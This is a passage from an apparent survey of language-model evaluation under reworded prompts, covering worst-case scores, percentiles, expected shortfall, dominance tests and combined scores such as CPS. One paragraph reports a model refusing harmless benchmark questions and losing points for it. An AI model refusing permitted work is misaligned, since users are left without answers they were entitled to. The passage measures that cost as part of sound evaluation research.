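Errors in the variants are harder to deal with, because an item-level floor magnifies them. Suppose a share *p* of the variants are faulty and each item has *k* variants. If the faults are independent, the share of items with at least one faulty variant is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each item has 20 variants and 2% of variants are faulty, independently of one another, about 33% of items will have at least one faulty variant. These faults can lower the mean by at most 2 points, but they could lower an item-level worst-case score by up to 33 points.

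Fault rates of this size are realistic. In Faghih and colleagues' study, about one GSM8K paraphrase in 13 was doubtful. At that rate, with seven paraphrases per question, about 43% of the sets would contain at least one doubtful paraphrase. The models' results conflicted on far fewer questions, so many of the doubtful paraphrases evidently did no harm, but they could still explain a good part of the gap between the best-case and worst-case scores.

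Automatic checks miss some obvious errors. *VWEN* (2026), a study of paraphrasing in Vietnamese, reports that some models often turned questions into statements when asked to rephrase them. A common check, which tests whether each text implies the other, passed about 60% to 68% of these statements. Faghih and colleagues also used this kind of check, but added a language-model judge and had people review about 1,250 pairs.

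People who check the questions closely find many more problems. Before publishing *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of questions that people had found easy. They threw out 115, nearly half, for problems such as unclear questions, variants that changed the task and wrong reference answers. Without the audit, an evaluator would have counted many of these problems as model failures.

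Evaluators can save work by reading only the failures, because a variant that the model answers correctly does not lower the worst-case score. For Phi-4 on GSM8K, they would review the 276 problems that it got right originally but wrong under some variant. A reviewer who finds one fair variant with a truly wrong answer can leave the problem marked as a failure and skip its other variants. Kelly and colleagues used a language model for a similar check of their grader. The language model read one failed answer for each of 1,492 model-question pairs and flagged only about 3% of these answers as possibly acceptable.

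Worst-case scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless. That seems right for a measure of reliability, since a user who gets a refusal has no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of its tries, but this lowered its score on the measure that requires 16 right answers by 4.4 points.

### Wordings that nobody tested

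The lowest score found is only an upper bound on the true worst-case score, because testing more wordings can lower it but never raise it. A model that answers an item incorrectly under 14% of all wordings still has about a 5% chance of answering it correctly under all 20 wordings picked at random. An evaluator who tried 20 wordings should therefore claim that the model answers the item correctly under those 20, rather than "under every wording".

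The measured worst-case score can be too low because of faulty variants or overly strict graders, or too high because the test left out some wordings. Until someone checks the failures, a figure like Phi-4's 38.2% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst case.

Evaluators also have to decide which wordings are reasonable. Cao and colleagues included only fluent paraphrases because they expect a model to do worse on a badly written prompt. But many real requests contain mistakes, and a tutoring service for children would want its worst-case score to cover them. Thakur and colleagues included problems rewritten as computer programs, which few of those children would type. One unusual style can determine the worst-case score for the whole test. A low percentile, such as the 5th, reduces this problem by ignoring the few worst results. Evaluators can instead report a separate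 worst-case score for each style of wording, so that the tutoring service can disregard the programs and look at the misspelled questions.

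## Reporting percentiles, ranges or the whole distribution

The maximum, the mean and the worst case suit different readers, and an evaluator who publishes a benchmark score usually doesn't know who will read it. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore propose estimating a model's score under every prompt in a large set and reporting the distribution of scores. Each reader can then take the figure that fits their use.

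### The distribution and quantile functions

Two functions describe the scores $S_1, \dots, S_I$ of the *I* prompts:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathbf{1}[S_i \le x] \qquad Q(p) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge p\}$$

The distribution function *F(x)* is the share of prompts that score *x* or lower. The quantile function *Q(p)* converts a share back to a score. For example, *Q*(0.05), the 5th percentile, is the lowest score *x* for which at least 5% of the prompts score *x* or lower.

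Suppose a model gets these scores under 20 prompts, sorted from worst to best:

31, 44, 52, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 72, 74, 82%

Seven of the 20 prompts score 60% or lower, so *F*(60) is 0.35. Each prompt makes up 5% of the list, so the 5th percentile is the lowest score (31%), the median is the tenth lowest (63%), and the 95th percentile is the nineteenth lowest (74%). The mean is 62%.

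The 95th percentile is 8 points below the maximum, which comes from one unusually good prompt. The 5th percentile is the same as the minimum because there are only 20 prompts, so a single faulty prompt could determine it. With 100 prompts it would be the fifth-lowest score, and the four lowest could fall to zero without changing it.

Percentiles also give a steadier measure of variation than the spread. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends reporting the interquartile range, the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile, when a model answers the same questions several times. In this list, the interquartile range is 11 points (from 57% to 68%), while the spread is 51 points.

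PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, tests a model on a small share of the combinations of template and question and predicts the remaining scores. It can estimate percentiles over 100 templates with about as much computation as two single-template evaluations.

### Fifteen models under 100 templates

Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, using 100 prompt templates. A program generated the templates by changing separators, spacing and similar formatting features.

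Over the whole benchmark, the template made little difference to a model's score, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. But within a single subject, the best and worst templates gave scores about 10 points apart for most models. Some of that gap is noise, since a subject has only about 250 questions on average.

The ranking of the templates varied from model to model. Kendall's W measures agreement between several rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. Across the 15 models' template rankings for a given subject, W was never much above 0.25. Even for one model, the best templates in one subject were often not the best in another. W across subjects was highest for the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, at 0.45, and only 0.10 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. A template's gains in some subjects can therefore cancel its losses in others, and percentiles for the whole benchmark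 hide this. The percentiles for chemistry are more useful to someone who wants a model for chemistry questions.

### Percentiles as kinds of user

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt engineer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as the score someone unfamiliar with prompting might get. This makes the figures easy to understand, but it is accurate only if the prompts resemble what these users write.

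The MMLU templates probably don't capture the difference between expert and beginner prompts, because the templates differ in formatting, such as commas and spaces. An expert might also ask the model to reason step by step, which accounted for most of the 6-point gain that Aali and colleagues found. The 95th percentile score across a set of reformatted templates could therefore be well below what an expert would achieve.

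The 5th percentile is probably too high as an estimate of the scores beginners would get. For *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students described small programs in English, and a language model tried to write the code. The model produced a working program from an expert's description of every problem, but only 187 of the students' 637 first descriptions worked.

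Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used the same prompts to find out why. Replacing the students' loose terms with correct technical ones rarely helped, but prompts that left out necessary information almost always failed. One student explained how to add up a grocery bill without mentioning that the total should have two decimal places. That description asks for a slightly different program, so a check for equivalent meaning would reject it as a prompt variant. A percentile over valid variants therefore can't measure this kind of failure.

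Those models are old, but current ones also do worse when users phrase the task themselves. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. Another language model played 44 users and asked for each task in their words. On average, the models met 68.9% of the requirements with the benchmark's own instructions, compared with 50.4% for simulated experts in the task's field, 44.5% for busy professionals, 41.4% for young adults and 40.2% for older people.

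These requests were not strict variants either, because the simulated users could leave out requirements or add their own. In about 11% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped early because the user asked it to. But in about 60%, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and still got it wrong, so omissions and early stops don't explain most of the losses. The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from second with the original instructions to seventh with the older users' requests, while Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first. A company serving older people would learn more from a test with their requests than from a low percentile over general paraphrases.

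Machine-written paraphrases may miss whole styles of writing. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for five kinds of rewording, including formal English and African American English, and compared the results with free paraphrasing. On a test of social bias, Llama 3 8B's accuracy changed by 0.12% on average over the five kinds, but it rose by 1.92% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. These effects are small, but pooling all the paraphrases would have hidden them. Chataigner and colleagues used rules because privacy restrictions make real users' prompts hard to obtain. Faghih and colleagues likewise regard their carefully checked paraphrases as a lower bound on the variation in real requests.

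To find out what the least successful 5% of users get, an evaluator has to average each person's results and then take the percentile over those averages. A percentile over prompts doesn't measure this, even with a perfect sample of real prompts, because most people write some good prompts and some bad ones. Without results for individual users, a label like "5th percentile of 100 reformatted templates" is more accurate than "novice performance".

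### The average of the worst prompts

A percentile doesn't show how low the scores below it are. Suppose two models each have a 5th percentile of 50% over 100 prompts. The first model's five lowest scores are 46, 47, 48, 49 and 50%, and the second's are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Someone using one of the five lowest-scoring prompts would much prefer the first model.

Expected shortfall, a measure of risk from finance, captures this difference. It is the average of the worst share *p* of the results:

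$$\text{ES}(p) = \frac{1}{p}\int_0^p Q(t)\,dt$$

The average score over the worst 5% of prompts is 48% for the first model and 30% for the second. This is the score a user can expect if their wording is among the worst 5%. One faulty prompt affects this average less than it affects the worst-case score, because the average covers five prompts and each has a fifth of the weight.

### When every percentile favours the same model

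Sometimes the choice of statistic doesn't matter. Model X has first-order stochastic dominance over model Y if its score is at least as high at every percentile:

$$Q_X(p) \ge Q_Y(p) \quad \text{for all } 0 < p \le 1$$

If model X scores at least as high as model Y at every percentile, then X's maximum, mean, median, minimum and expected shortfall are also at least as high as Y's, though its spread may still be larger. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* that anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose X, however they feel about risk. Llama 3 70B Instruct meets this condition on MMLU as a whole because it comes first under every template, and therefore at every percentile.

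Models A and B from the earlier example don't have such a simple relationship. The table sorts each model's five scores from lowest to highest and gives the running average.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| Model B | 69% | 70% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Model A, average so far | 40% | 45% | 50% | 58.8% | 65% |
| Model B, average so far | 69% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 72% |

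B is ahead on the three lowest scores and A on the two highest, so neither model first-order dominates the other. B is ahead at every percentile up to the 60th, and A is ahead above that.

A weaker condition, second-order dominance, compares expected shortfalls instead of percentiles. B meets this condition because its running average is higher at every step. A result that Nitsure and colleagues cite implies that anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk should choose B if the prompt is drawn at random from the five. The result doesn't apply to a developer who can choose the prompt.

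Nitsure and colleagues applied these ideas to test items rather than prompts. They compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic measures into one score for each response. The percentile curves gave no clear order, but the expected shortfalls separated the models better and showed Flan-T5 to be the riskiest. A common leaderboard method, which counts how often each model beats the others, ranked Flan-T5 sixth because it does not account for how bad a model's worst responses are.

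### Ranges beside averages

A simpler option is to publish the lowest and highest scores next to the mean, as NVIDIA researchers did in *SCORE*. They tested nine open models on competition mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro, and AGIEval, which uses questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT. The table shows four models' results on AGIEval across 18 runs that varied the prompt, the order of the answer options or the random seed.

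| | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.0% | 75.3% | 77.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.2% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 82.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.2% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 76.2% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 65.6% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 69.1% |

Yi's highest score is nearly as high as that of Llama 3 70B, a model twice its size, but Yi's lowest score is 8 points lower. Reporting only the highest scores would hide this gap. Llama 3.1 405B's lowest score is above the highest score of each of the other three models, so the ranges alone show that it dominates them. When ranges overlap, readers need the percentiles in between to check for dominance.

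The last column gives the share of pairs of runs in which a model chose the same answer to a question, right or wrong. A model's scores can stay within a narrow range even when its answers change. When only the random seed changed, Llama 3.1 405B's score on MMLU-Pro stayed between 72.6% and 72.9%, but two runs gave the same answer only 83.3% of the time. A model can also repeat the same wrong answers. Under the same conditions, Qwen 2 7B repeated its answers 95.8% of the time on AGIEval but got only about 56% right.

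A single prompt can change a range a lot. Mistral Large's minimum of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro came from a prompt that told the model to reply with only a single letter. Every model scored unusually low on this prompt, probably because it left no room for reasoning. The NVIDIA researchers excluded it from most of their analysis to avoid exaggerating, and without it Mistral Large's lowest score was 59.2%. That choice is debatable, since many real users want a one-letter answer. With a larger set of prompts, a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would depend much less on whether one prompt is excluded.

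### The demand for one number

A leaderboard has to list models in some order, and a purchaser has to choose one. A page of percentiles for each model may not help either of them. Nitsure and colleagues accept that evaluators need a single overall measure, and they derive one from dominance. They square the gaps between two models' percentile curves, then calculate how much of the total comes from places where the supposedly better model is behind. For B against A, that share is

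$$\frac{11^2 + 15^2}{29^2 + 20^2 + 12^2 + 11^2 + 15^2} = \frac{346}{1731} \approx 0.20$$

A share of zero would mean full dominance. B "almost" dominates A at a tolerance of 0.25, one of three that Nitsure and colleagues tried, but not at 0.08. To avoid choosing a tolerance, they average each model's share over all its rivals and rank the models by the result. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the test to several measures at once, which would suit a purchaser who cares about both accuracy and harmful language.

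This gives a leaderboard a single ranking without favouring any one percentile, but the choice to square the gaps gives large gaps extra weight. The result is harder to explain than a mean, and it still ranks B first, even for a developer who should buy A.

Purchasers need a single number, but which one depends on how they will use the model. A leaderboard can sort by the mean or median and let readers re-sort by the percentile that fits their use. Its maintainers should choose the default sort before they have any results, because developers will tend to quote whichever column makes their model look best. According to *SCORE*, announcements of new models already tend to emphasise the maximum.

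Keeping to one prompt doesn't avoid the problem. Maia Polo and colleagues had a language model grade four other models' answers using 100 versions of the grading instructions, and the ranking of the four models changed under 36% of the versions. Adding two columns to the table would take readers little extra effort. A purchaser who saw Model A's wide range beside its mean would know to consider the model only if they could choose the prompt.

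## Scores that combine peak performance with spread

Some buyers need a model with both a high peak and steady results. For example, a company whose platform offers dozens of tasks may tune the prompts for its own features but let customers write their own in a chat window. The maximum score describes performance on the tuned prompts, and the mean describes performance on the customers' prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues propose the combined performance score (CPS) for this situation, such as choosing a model for a suite of applications or a chatbot with many functions.

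### How the combined performance score works

The calculation starts with saturation (Sat), which measures how close a model's average score is to its best score:

$$\text{Sat} = 1 - (\text{MaxP} - \text{AvgP}) \qquad \text{CPS} = \text{Sat} \times \text{MaxP}$$

MaxP and AvgP are the best and average scores across prompts, written as fractions between 0 and 1. Model A has a best score of 0.90 and an average of 0.65, which gives it a saturation of 0.75 and a CPS of 0.675. Model B has a best score of 0.75 and an average of 0.72, so its saturation is 0.97 and its CPS is 0.728. B therefore ranks first on CPS, as it does on average score.

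Multiplying out the formula makes it easier to interpret:

$$\text{CPS} = (1 - \text{MaxP}) \times \text{MaxP} + \text{MaxP} \times \text{AvgP}$$

CPS is a weighted average of the best and average scores, and the weight on the best score shrinks as that score rises. The best score gets 10% of the weight for Model A and 25% for Model B.

A sliding weight is reasonable in some ways. If no prompt gets a model above 30%, the company first needs a prompt that works, and if the best prompt already gets 95%, the other prompts have more room to improve. But the sliding weight makes comparisons between models odd, because CPS assumes a different mix of requests for each model, while the company would send both the same mix. Model A's score of 67.5% is the share of requests it would answer correctly if 10% of them used its best prompt and the rest used prompts drawn at random. Model B's score of 72.8%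 assumes that 25% of requests use its best prompt.

CPS is a weighted average of the maximum and the mean, so a high peak raises it and unsteadiness never pulls it below the mean. A model that scores 65% on every prompt has a CPS of 0.65, while Model A, which has the same mean but is far less steady, has a CPS of 0.675. Falcon averaged 17% on the rhyming task but reached 74% with its best prompt, so its CPS would be about 0.32, nearly twice its average.

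### How a better prompt can lower the score

A model's CPS can fall even when the model improves on one prompt and gets worse on none. Suppose a model scores 0.40 on nine prompts and 0.70 on a tenth. Its average is 0.43, its saturation is 0.73 and its CPS is 0.511. If the tenth score rises to 0.90 and the others stay the same, the average rises to 0.45, but saturation falls to 0.55 and CPS falls to 0.495.

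Mizrahi and colleagues do not mention this property when they introduce CPS, but it follows from their formula. Let *x* be the best of *I* scores and *r* the average of the others. Substituting the mean of all *I* scores into the formula gives

$$\text{CPS}(x) = x\left(1 + \frac{I-1}{I}\,r\right) - \frac{I-1}{I}\,x^2$$

The curve rises at first, but the squared term eventually pulls it down. It turns at

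$$x^* = \frac{I}{2(I-1)} + \frac{r}{2}$$

With ten prompts and *r* = 0.40, the turning point is about 0.756, and any further improvement on the best prompt lowers CPS. A developer whose best prompt scores 0.90 could raise the model's CPS from 0.495 to 0.514 by reducing that prompt's score to about 0.756. With many prompts, the turning point is about halfway between *r* and 1.

The problem can't occur with two prompts, because the turning point is then at least 1. With more prompts, it can occur only if *r* is below (*I* − 2)/(*I* − 1), which is 0.80 for six prompts and about 0.89 for ten. Improving a prompt that isn't the best raises CPS, as long as it doesn't overtake the best.

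Mizrahi and colleagues compare CPS to the F1 score, a common measure for systems that search for or label things. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's finds that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 never falls when either precision or recall rises and the other stays the same. CPS also rises with each of its two factors when the other is fixed. But a higher best score lowers saturation, so an evaluator can't raise one factor without changing the other.

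Applying the F1 formula directly to MaxP and AvgP would avoid this. The model with a best score of 0.70 would then rise from 0.533 to 0.600 when its best score improves to 0.90. This version would also rank Model A above Model B, by 0.755 to 0.735, so which model ranks higher depends on which of the two similar formulas is used.

### CPS on an Italian leaderboard

*Evalita-LLM* (2025), by Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, makes the most extensive use of CPS. It is a benchmark of ten tasks based on texts originally written in Italian. Six tasks are multiple-choice, such as judging the sentiment of tweets and answering questions from medical entrance exams. Each has six prompt templates, which differ in whether they describe the task, whether they ask a question or give a statement to complete, and whether they list the possible answers. In the other four tasks, the model writes its own answer,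 such as a summary of a news article. These tasks take more computation, so each has only two templates.

*A Leaderboard for Benchmarking LLMs on Italian* (Magnini, Madeddu and colleagues, 2025) ranks 23 open models by their average CPS over the ten tasks. Gemma 3 27B came first both with five worked examples in the prompt (57.4 out of 100) and without examples (50.3). The lowest score with examples was 35.1. The team started with about 20 candidate templates per task and discarded those that gave weak results across models, so the models' results probably vary less across prompts than they would have with the full set.

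CPS usually ranked models in nearly the same order as the mean. During development, Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues tested six unnamed models without worked examples. The two rankings were identical on three of the six multiple-choice tasks, and on each of the other three, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places.

On the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations, the mean and CPS ranked different models first. LLM-4 scored 39.5 and 40.1 on the two templates, while LLM-6 scored 48.3 and 28.2. LLM-4 had the higher mean (39.8 to 38.3), but LLM-6 had the higher CPS (43.5 to 40.0). CPS is meant to reward steadiness, but it put the less steady model first because scores on this task were low, which gave the peak about half the weight.

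The results on a task about frequently asked questions are stranger. The scores for the first two models in the table come from the development tests. The scores for the other two come from the public *EVALITA-LLM Leaderboard*, where their prompts included five examples.

| | Best prompt | Average | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-5 | 98.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| LLM-2 | 87.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
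| Phi-3 Medium | 81.3 | 45.5 | 52.2 |

In each pair, the model with the higher CPS has the lower best score and the lower average. Gemma 2 9B's best score across the six templates is 17 points higher than Phi-3 Medium's, and its average is nearly 6 points higher. A developer who picks the best template, or a user whose wording resembles one of the six at random, can therefore expect a higher score from Gemma 2 9B, even though Phi-3 Medium has the higher CPS.

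The marking method caused part of the gap between a model's best and average scores, so saturation on this task depends on the marking method as well as the model. LLM-5 got over 90% on the two templates that list the possible answers but under 30% on the other four, where guessing would give about 25%. On those four, the marking program picks the answer the model gives the highest total probability, which penalises long answers. Adjusting for length raised LLM-2's score on the plain-question template from 30.4 to 46.4.

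On the public leaderboard, ranking models by the mean of their ten prompt averages gives the same top three as CPS. Qwen2.5 72B is fourth on the mean but sixth on CPS, behind Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma gains most on a task about linking medical tests to their results, where it scored 50.7 and 42.0 with the two templates, so its CPS is 2.1 points above its mean. Qwen scored 37.7 and 37.3 on the same task, so its CPS is only 0.1 points above its mean.

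### Blends that subtract for variation

Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, propose a score that does penalise unsteadiness. They adapted it from the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare the return on an investment with its risk:

$$\text{Sharpe score} = \frac{\text{AvgP}}{\alpha\sigma + 1}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across templates, and the evaluator chooses α to set the size of the penalty. The default is α = 1. At α = 0, the score is the mean.

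The Sharpe score penalizes variation more heavily in better models. If a model's standard deviation rises by one point, its mean has to rise by α times its Sharpe score to keep that score unchanged. With α = 1, that is about 0.7 points for a model with a Sharpe score of 0.7 and 0.2 points for one with a score of 0.2. This would suit a buyer who minds variation more in a good model than in a poor one. The evaluator also has to state whether scores are fractions or percentages, because the penalty is far larger with percentages. Model A's mean is divided by about 1.2 with fractions and by about 20.5 with percentages.

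Sakai and colleagues tested 15 models on corresponding English and Japanese tasks, with 8 to 18 templates per task. They took the models further trained on the Japanese tasks and ranked them repeatedly while raising α, which sets the penalty for variation across templates, from 0 to 2. The order hardly changed for reading comprehension or commonsense questions, but it changed often for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models with high averages generally varied less, which limits how much the penalty can change a ranking.

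A simpler version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

$$\text{AvgP} - k\sigma$$

This score subtracts *k* points from average accuracy for each point of standard deviation, however good the model is. If scores across prompts followed a bell curve, *k* = 1.64 would give the 5th percentile, so the score might suit someone who wants to know how low accuracy is likely to fall. But unusually high scores increase the standard deviation as well as unusually low ones, so two models with very different lowest scores can get the same result.

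Subtracting the standard deviation also penalizes improvement more severely than CPS does. With *k* = 1, a model that scores 0.40 on all ten prompts gets 0.40, but raising one of those scores to 0.90 lowers the result to 0.30. Improving one of ten equal scores lowers the result whenever *k* is above one-third. The Sharpe score with α = 1 falls too, but only from 0.40 to 0.39. Few purchasers would want this, except perhaps an office that hires human checkers according to the expected number of errors, where having more or fewer errors than expected costs money.

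A weighted sum of the mean and the minimum never falls when the score on any prompt improves. With equal weights, a one-point gain in the minimum counts as much as a one-point gain in the mean. That would suit a public service willing to give up some overall accuracy to protect the people whose wording works worst. But half of the score depends on a single prompt, which may be faulty, so a low percentile would be safer than the minimum.

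The next table applies these blends to Models A and B and to a steady model that scores 65% on every prompt.

| | Model A | Model B | Steady model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | 0.675 | 0.728 | 0.650 |
| Half maximum, half mean | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.650 |
| Sharpe score, α = 1 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.650 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.455 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Half mean, half minimum | 0.525 | 0.705 | 0.650 |

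Model A is first, second or last depending on the blend, with the same five prompt scores each time.

### Separate scores and published exchange rates

Several researchers avoid the problem by reporting accuracy and steadiness separately. Sadrieh does this and warns that a model can look steady because it always fails, so one of Sadrieh's measures of variation covers only the examples that the model solves under at least one template. Saturation has the same weakness, since a model that gets every question wrong has a perfect saturation of 1. CPS corrects this by multiplying saturation by MaxP, which gives such a model a score of zero.

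*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in a model's results into a part due to differences in item difficulty and a part due to rewording. Its brittleness score is the share due to rewording. This score should be reported with accuracy, because it doesn't measure how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 items under ten prompts and makes ten mistakes, each on a different item. It is 99% accurate, but its brittleness is about 91%. A model that always gets the same half of the items right has a brittleness of zero but is only 50% accurate.

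*PARC* (2025), a framework for testing models that read both images and text, combines accuracy with the model's certainty in a "reliability" score and measures consistency between prompt variants separately. *SHARP* (2026) measures social harm over a set of different requests, so its variation doesn't come from rewording. It reports the average risk, the standard deviation and the average over the worst 5% of requests, and uses the last as its main safety comparison. That comparison ignores the other 95% of requests. A safety reviewer might accept this, but a purchaser comparing everyday usefulness would not.

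Defenders of combined scores can reply that separate columns only postpone the decision. Anyone who uses a maximum and a mean to pick a model trades one against the other, usually without saying at what rate. Any single ranking based on both needs such a rate, and readers can inspect a published formula, challenge it and recalculate the ranking. Sakai and colleagues help by showing how the order changes with α. The Italian leaderboard lists each model's average, standard deviation and best score beside its CPS, so readers can apply a different formula.

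This is a good argument for publishing some rate, but a weak one for the rate in CPS, which changes from model to model and can penalise an improvement. A company running a platform could instead take the rate from its own traffic. If a share *w* of requests will use tuned prompts and customers will word the rest themselves, the expected score is

$$w \times \text{MaxP} + (1-w) \times \text{AvgP}$$

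provided that the prompts in the test resemble the customers' own. This score never falls when a prompt improves. It puts Model A ahead of Model B if more than about 32% of requests use tuned prompts, a share the company can look up in its records.

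## Whether the choice of statistic changes which model ranks first

If the maximum, the mean and the worst case all put models in the same order, a buyer who only wanted the best model could use any of the three statistics. The choice would still matter for absolute claims, such as whether a model is accurate enough to deploy or has crossed a danger threshold. Models A and B, whose scores are invented, change places depending on the statistic. Real models do too, but more often in the middle of a ranking than at the top, and many of the published reversals are small enough to be noise.

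### Twenty models on 39 tasks

The experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. Sixteen of the models were open and had between 80 million and 15 billion parameters. The other four, from OpenAI, were included only in a smaller test. Ten tasks came from LMentry, 15 from BIG-bench Hard and 14 from BIG-bench Lite, a mixed set drawn from the same collection as BIG-bench Hard.

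For the first two benchmarks, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote paraphrases in three ways. It reworded the original instruction, described the task and then wrote new instructions for it, or did the latter in separate steps using sample inputs and outputs. One annotator checked every paraphrase and a second checked 375, of which both accepted more than 85%. The checks left an average of 240 valid instructions per LMentry task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task, each tested on 100 items. For BIG-bench Lite, the study used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand. These were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them.

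Mizrahi and colleagues first measured how well the prompts agreed about the order of the models, using Kendall's W, the measure that Maia Polo and colleagues applied to rankings of templates. To compute it, add up the ranks that each model gets from all the prompts, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is *S* divided by its largest possible value, which it reaches when every prompt gives the same ranking. For *m* prompts and *n* models,

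$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}} \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

For example, suppose three prompts rank three models in the orders XYZ, XZY and YXZ. The rank totals are 4, 6 and 8, so *S* is 8. The largest possible value of *S* is 18, so *W* is 8/18, or about 0.44.

W, which measures how closely the model rankings from different prompts agree, was 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks, 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard and 0.32 to 0.91 on BIG-bench Lite. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. A ranking from a single prompt is therefore unreliable on many of these tasks. But the mean and the maximum over 240 prompts could still rank the models in the same order when W is low, because W only compares individual prompts.

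The choice of statistic sometimes changes which model ranks first. On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon and Vicuna tied for first place on the maximum with 74%, although their averages were only 17% and 15%. Across all the LMentry tasks, models built on Meta's LLaMA scored about as high as models built on Google's older T5 on the maximum but tended to score lower on the mean, because many paraphrases made them fail almost completely. On most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction differed from the top three under the mean or the maximum. For the four OpenAI models, the ranking under the original instructions matched the ranking by mean on five of ten tasks and by maximum on four.

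A 57-point gap between a model's best and average scores is far too large to be luck on 100 items. However, most of the models are from 2023, and strict marking may explain some of the scores near zero. Mizrahi and colleagues give examples but don't count the tasks on which the model with the highest mean differs from the model with the highest maximum.

### Ranking two later sets of results again

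Cao and colleagues published worst, average and best scores for seven chatbots on their paraphrased requests. Sorting the models by each score gives three different orders.

| | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Llama 2 70B | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Llama 2 13B | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Mistral 7B | 7th | 4th | 4th |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Llama 2 7B | 4th | 6th | 5th |
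| Gemma 1.1 2B | 6th | 7th | 7th |

Most of the rank changes on the worst score (first column) mean little, because the benchmark has only about 100 requests and a score near 9% could have a standard error of up to 3 points. Llama 2 70B leads Gemma 7B by 9.4% to 8.7%, so it is safest to treat the two as about equal. The other five models lie within 1.2 points of one another, including Mistral, which drops from fourth on the average score to last. Gemma's 7.5-point lead on the best score is more likely to be real.

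The GSM8K results of Thakur and colleagues contain a similar swap. Granite 3.3 8B beats Llama 3.1 8B on the original wording, by 86.2% to 82.6%, but loses on the item-level worst score, by 15.2% to 18.8%. With 500 problems, chance alone could produce either gap of 3.6 points. The two models also swap places on MMLU, with gaps of 2.2 and 2.8 points, which makes the reversal a little more believable. The evidence is firmer that Granite is the more fragile of the two on GSM8K, where its score fell 71.0 points with rewording and Llama's fell 63.8.

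First place on GSM8K also changes. GPT-OSS-20B leads Phi-4 by 1.4 points on the original wording, but Phi-4 leads by 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500, on the worst score.

A change of statistic can also separate models that look equal. Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B are 1.4 points apart on the original wording of GSM8K, but their worst scores across prompt variants are 27.6% and 15.2%, a difference far outside the margin of error. On MMLU, however, their worst scores are less than 2 points apart, so Qwen's advantage may not extend to other subjects.

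### A reversal too large to be noise

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) reports a much clearer case. It tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which varied option order, prompt format and scoring method. With so many questions, each score has a standard error of less than 1 point. The table shows four of the models.

| | Standard set-up | Highest | Lowest | Right under all four prompt formats |
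|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0% | 88.6% | 30.6% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.2% | 83.2% | 52.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 82.2% | 83.5% | 51.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.9% | 80.4% | 55.9% | 52.9% |

Gemma 4 31B ranks first of the 12 models by highest score across prompt variants, but ninth by lowest score. Qwen3 14B ranks first by lowest score and sixth by highest.

Prompt variants explain only part of this. Two of the set-ups use the older scoring method based on the probabilities of the options, and Gemma fell to ninth and tenth place under those two. The last column takes each item's worst score over four prompt formats, with the option order and scoring method held fixed. Qwen3 14B is still first in that column, and Gemma is fifth.

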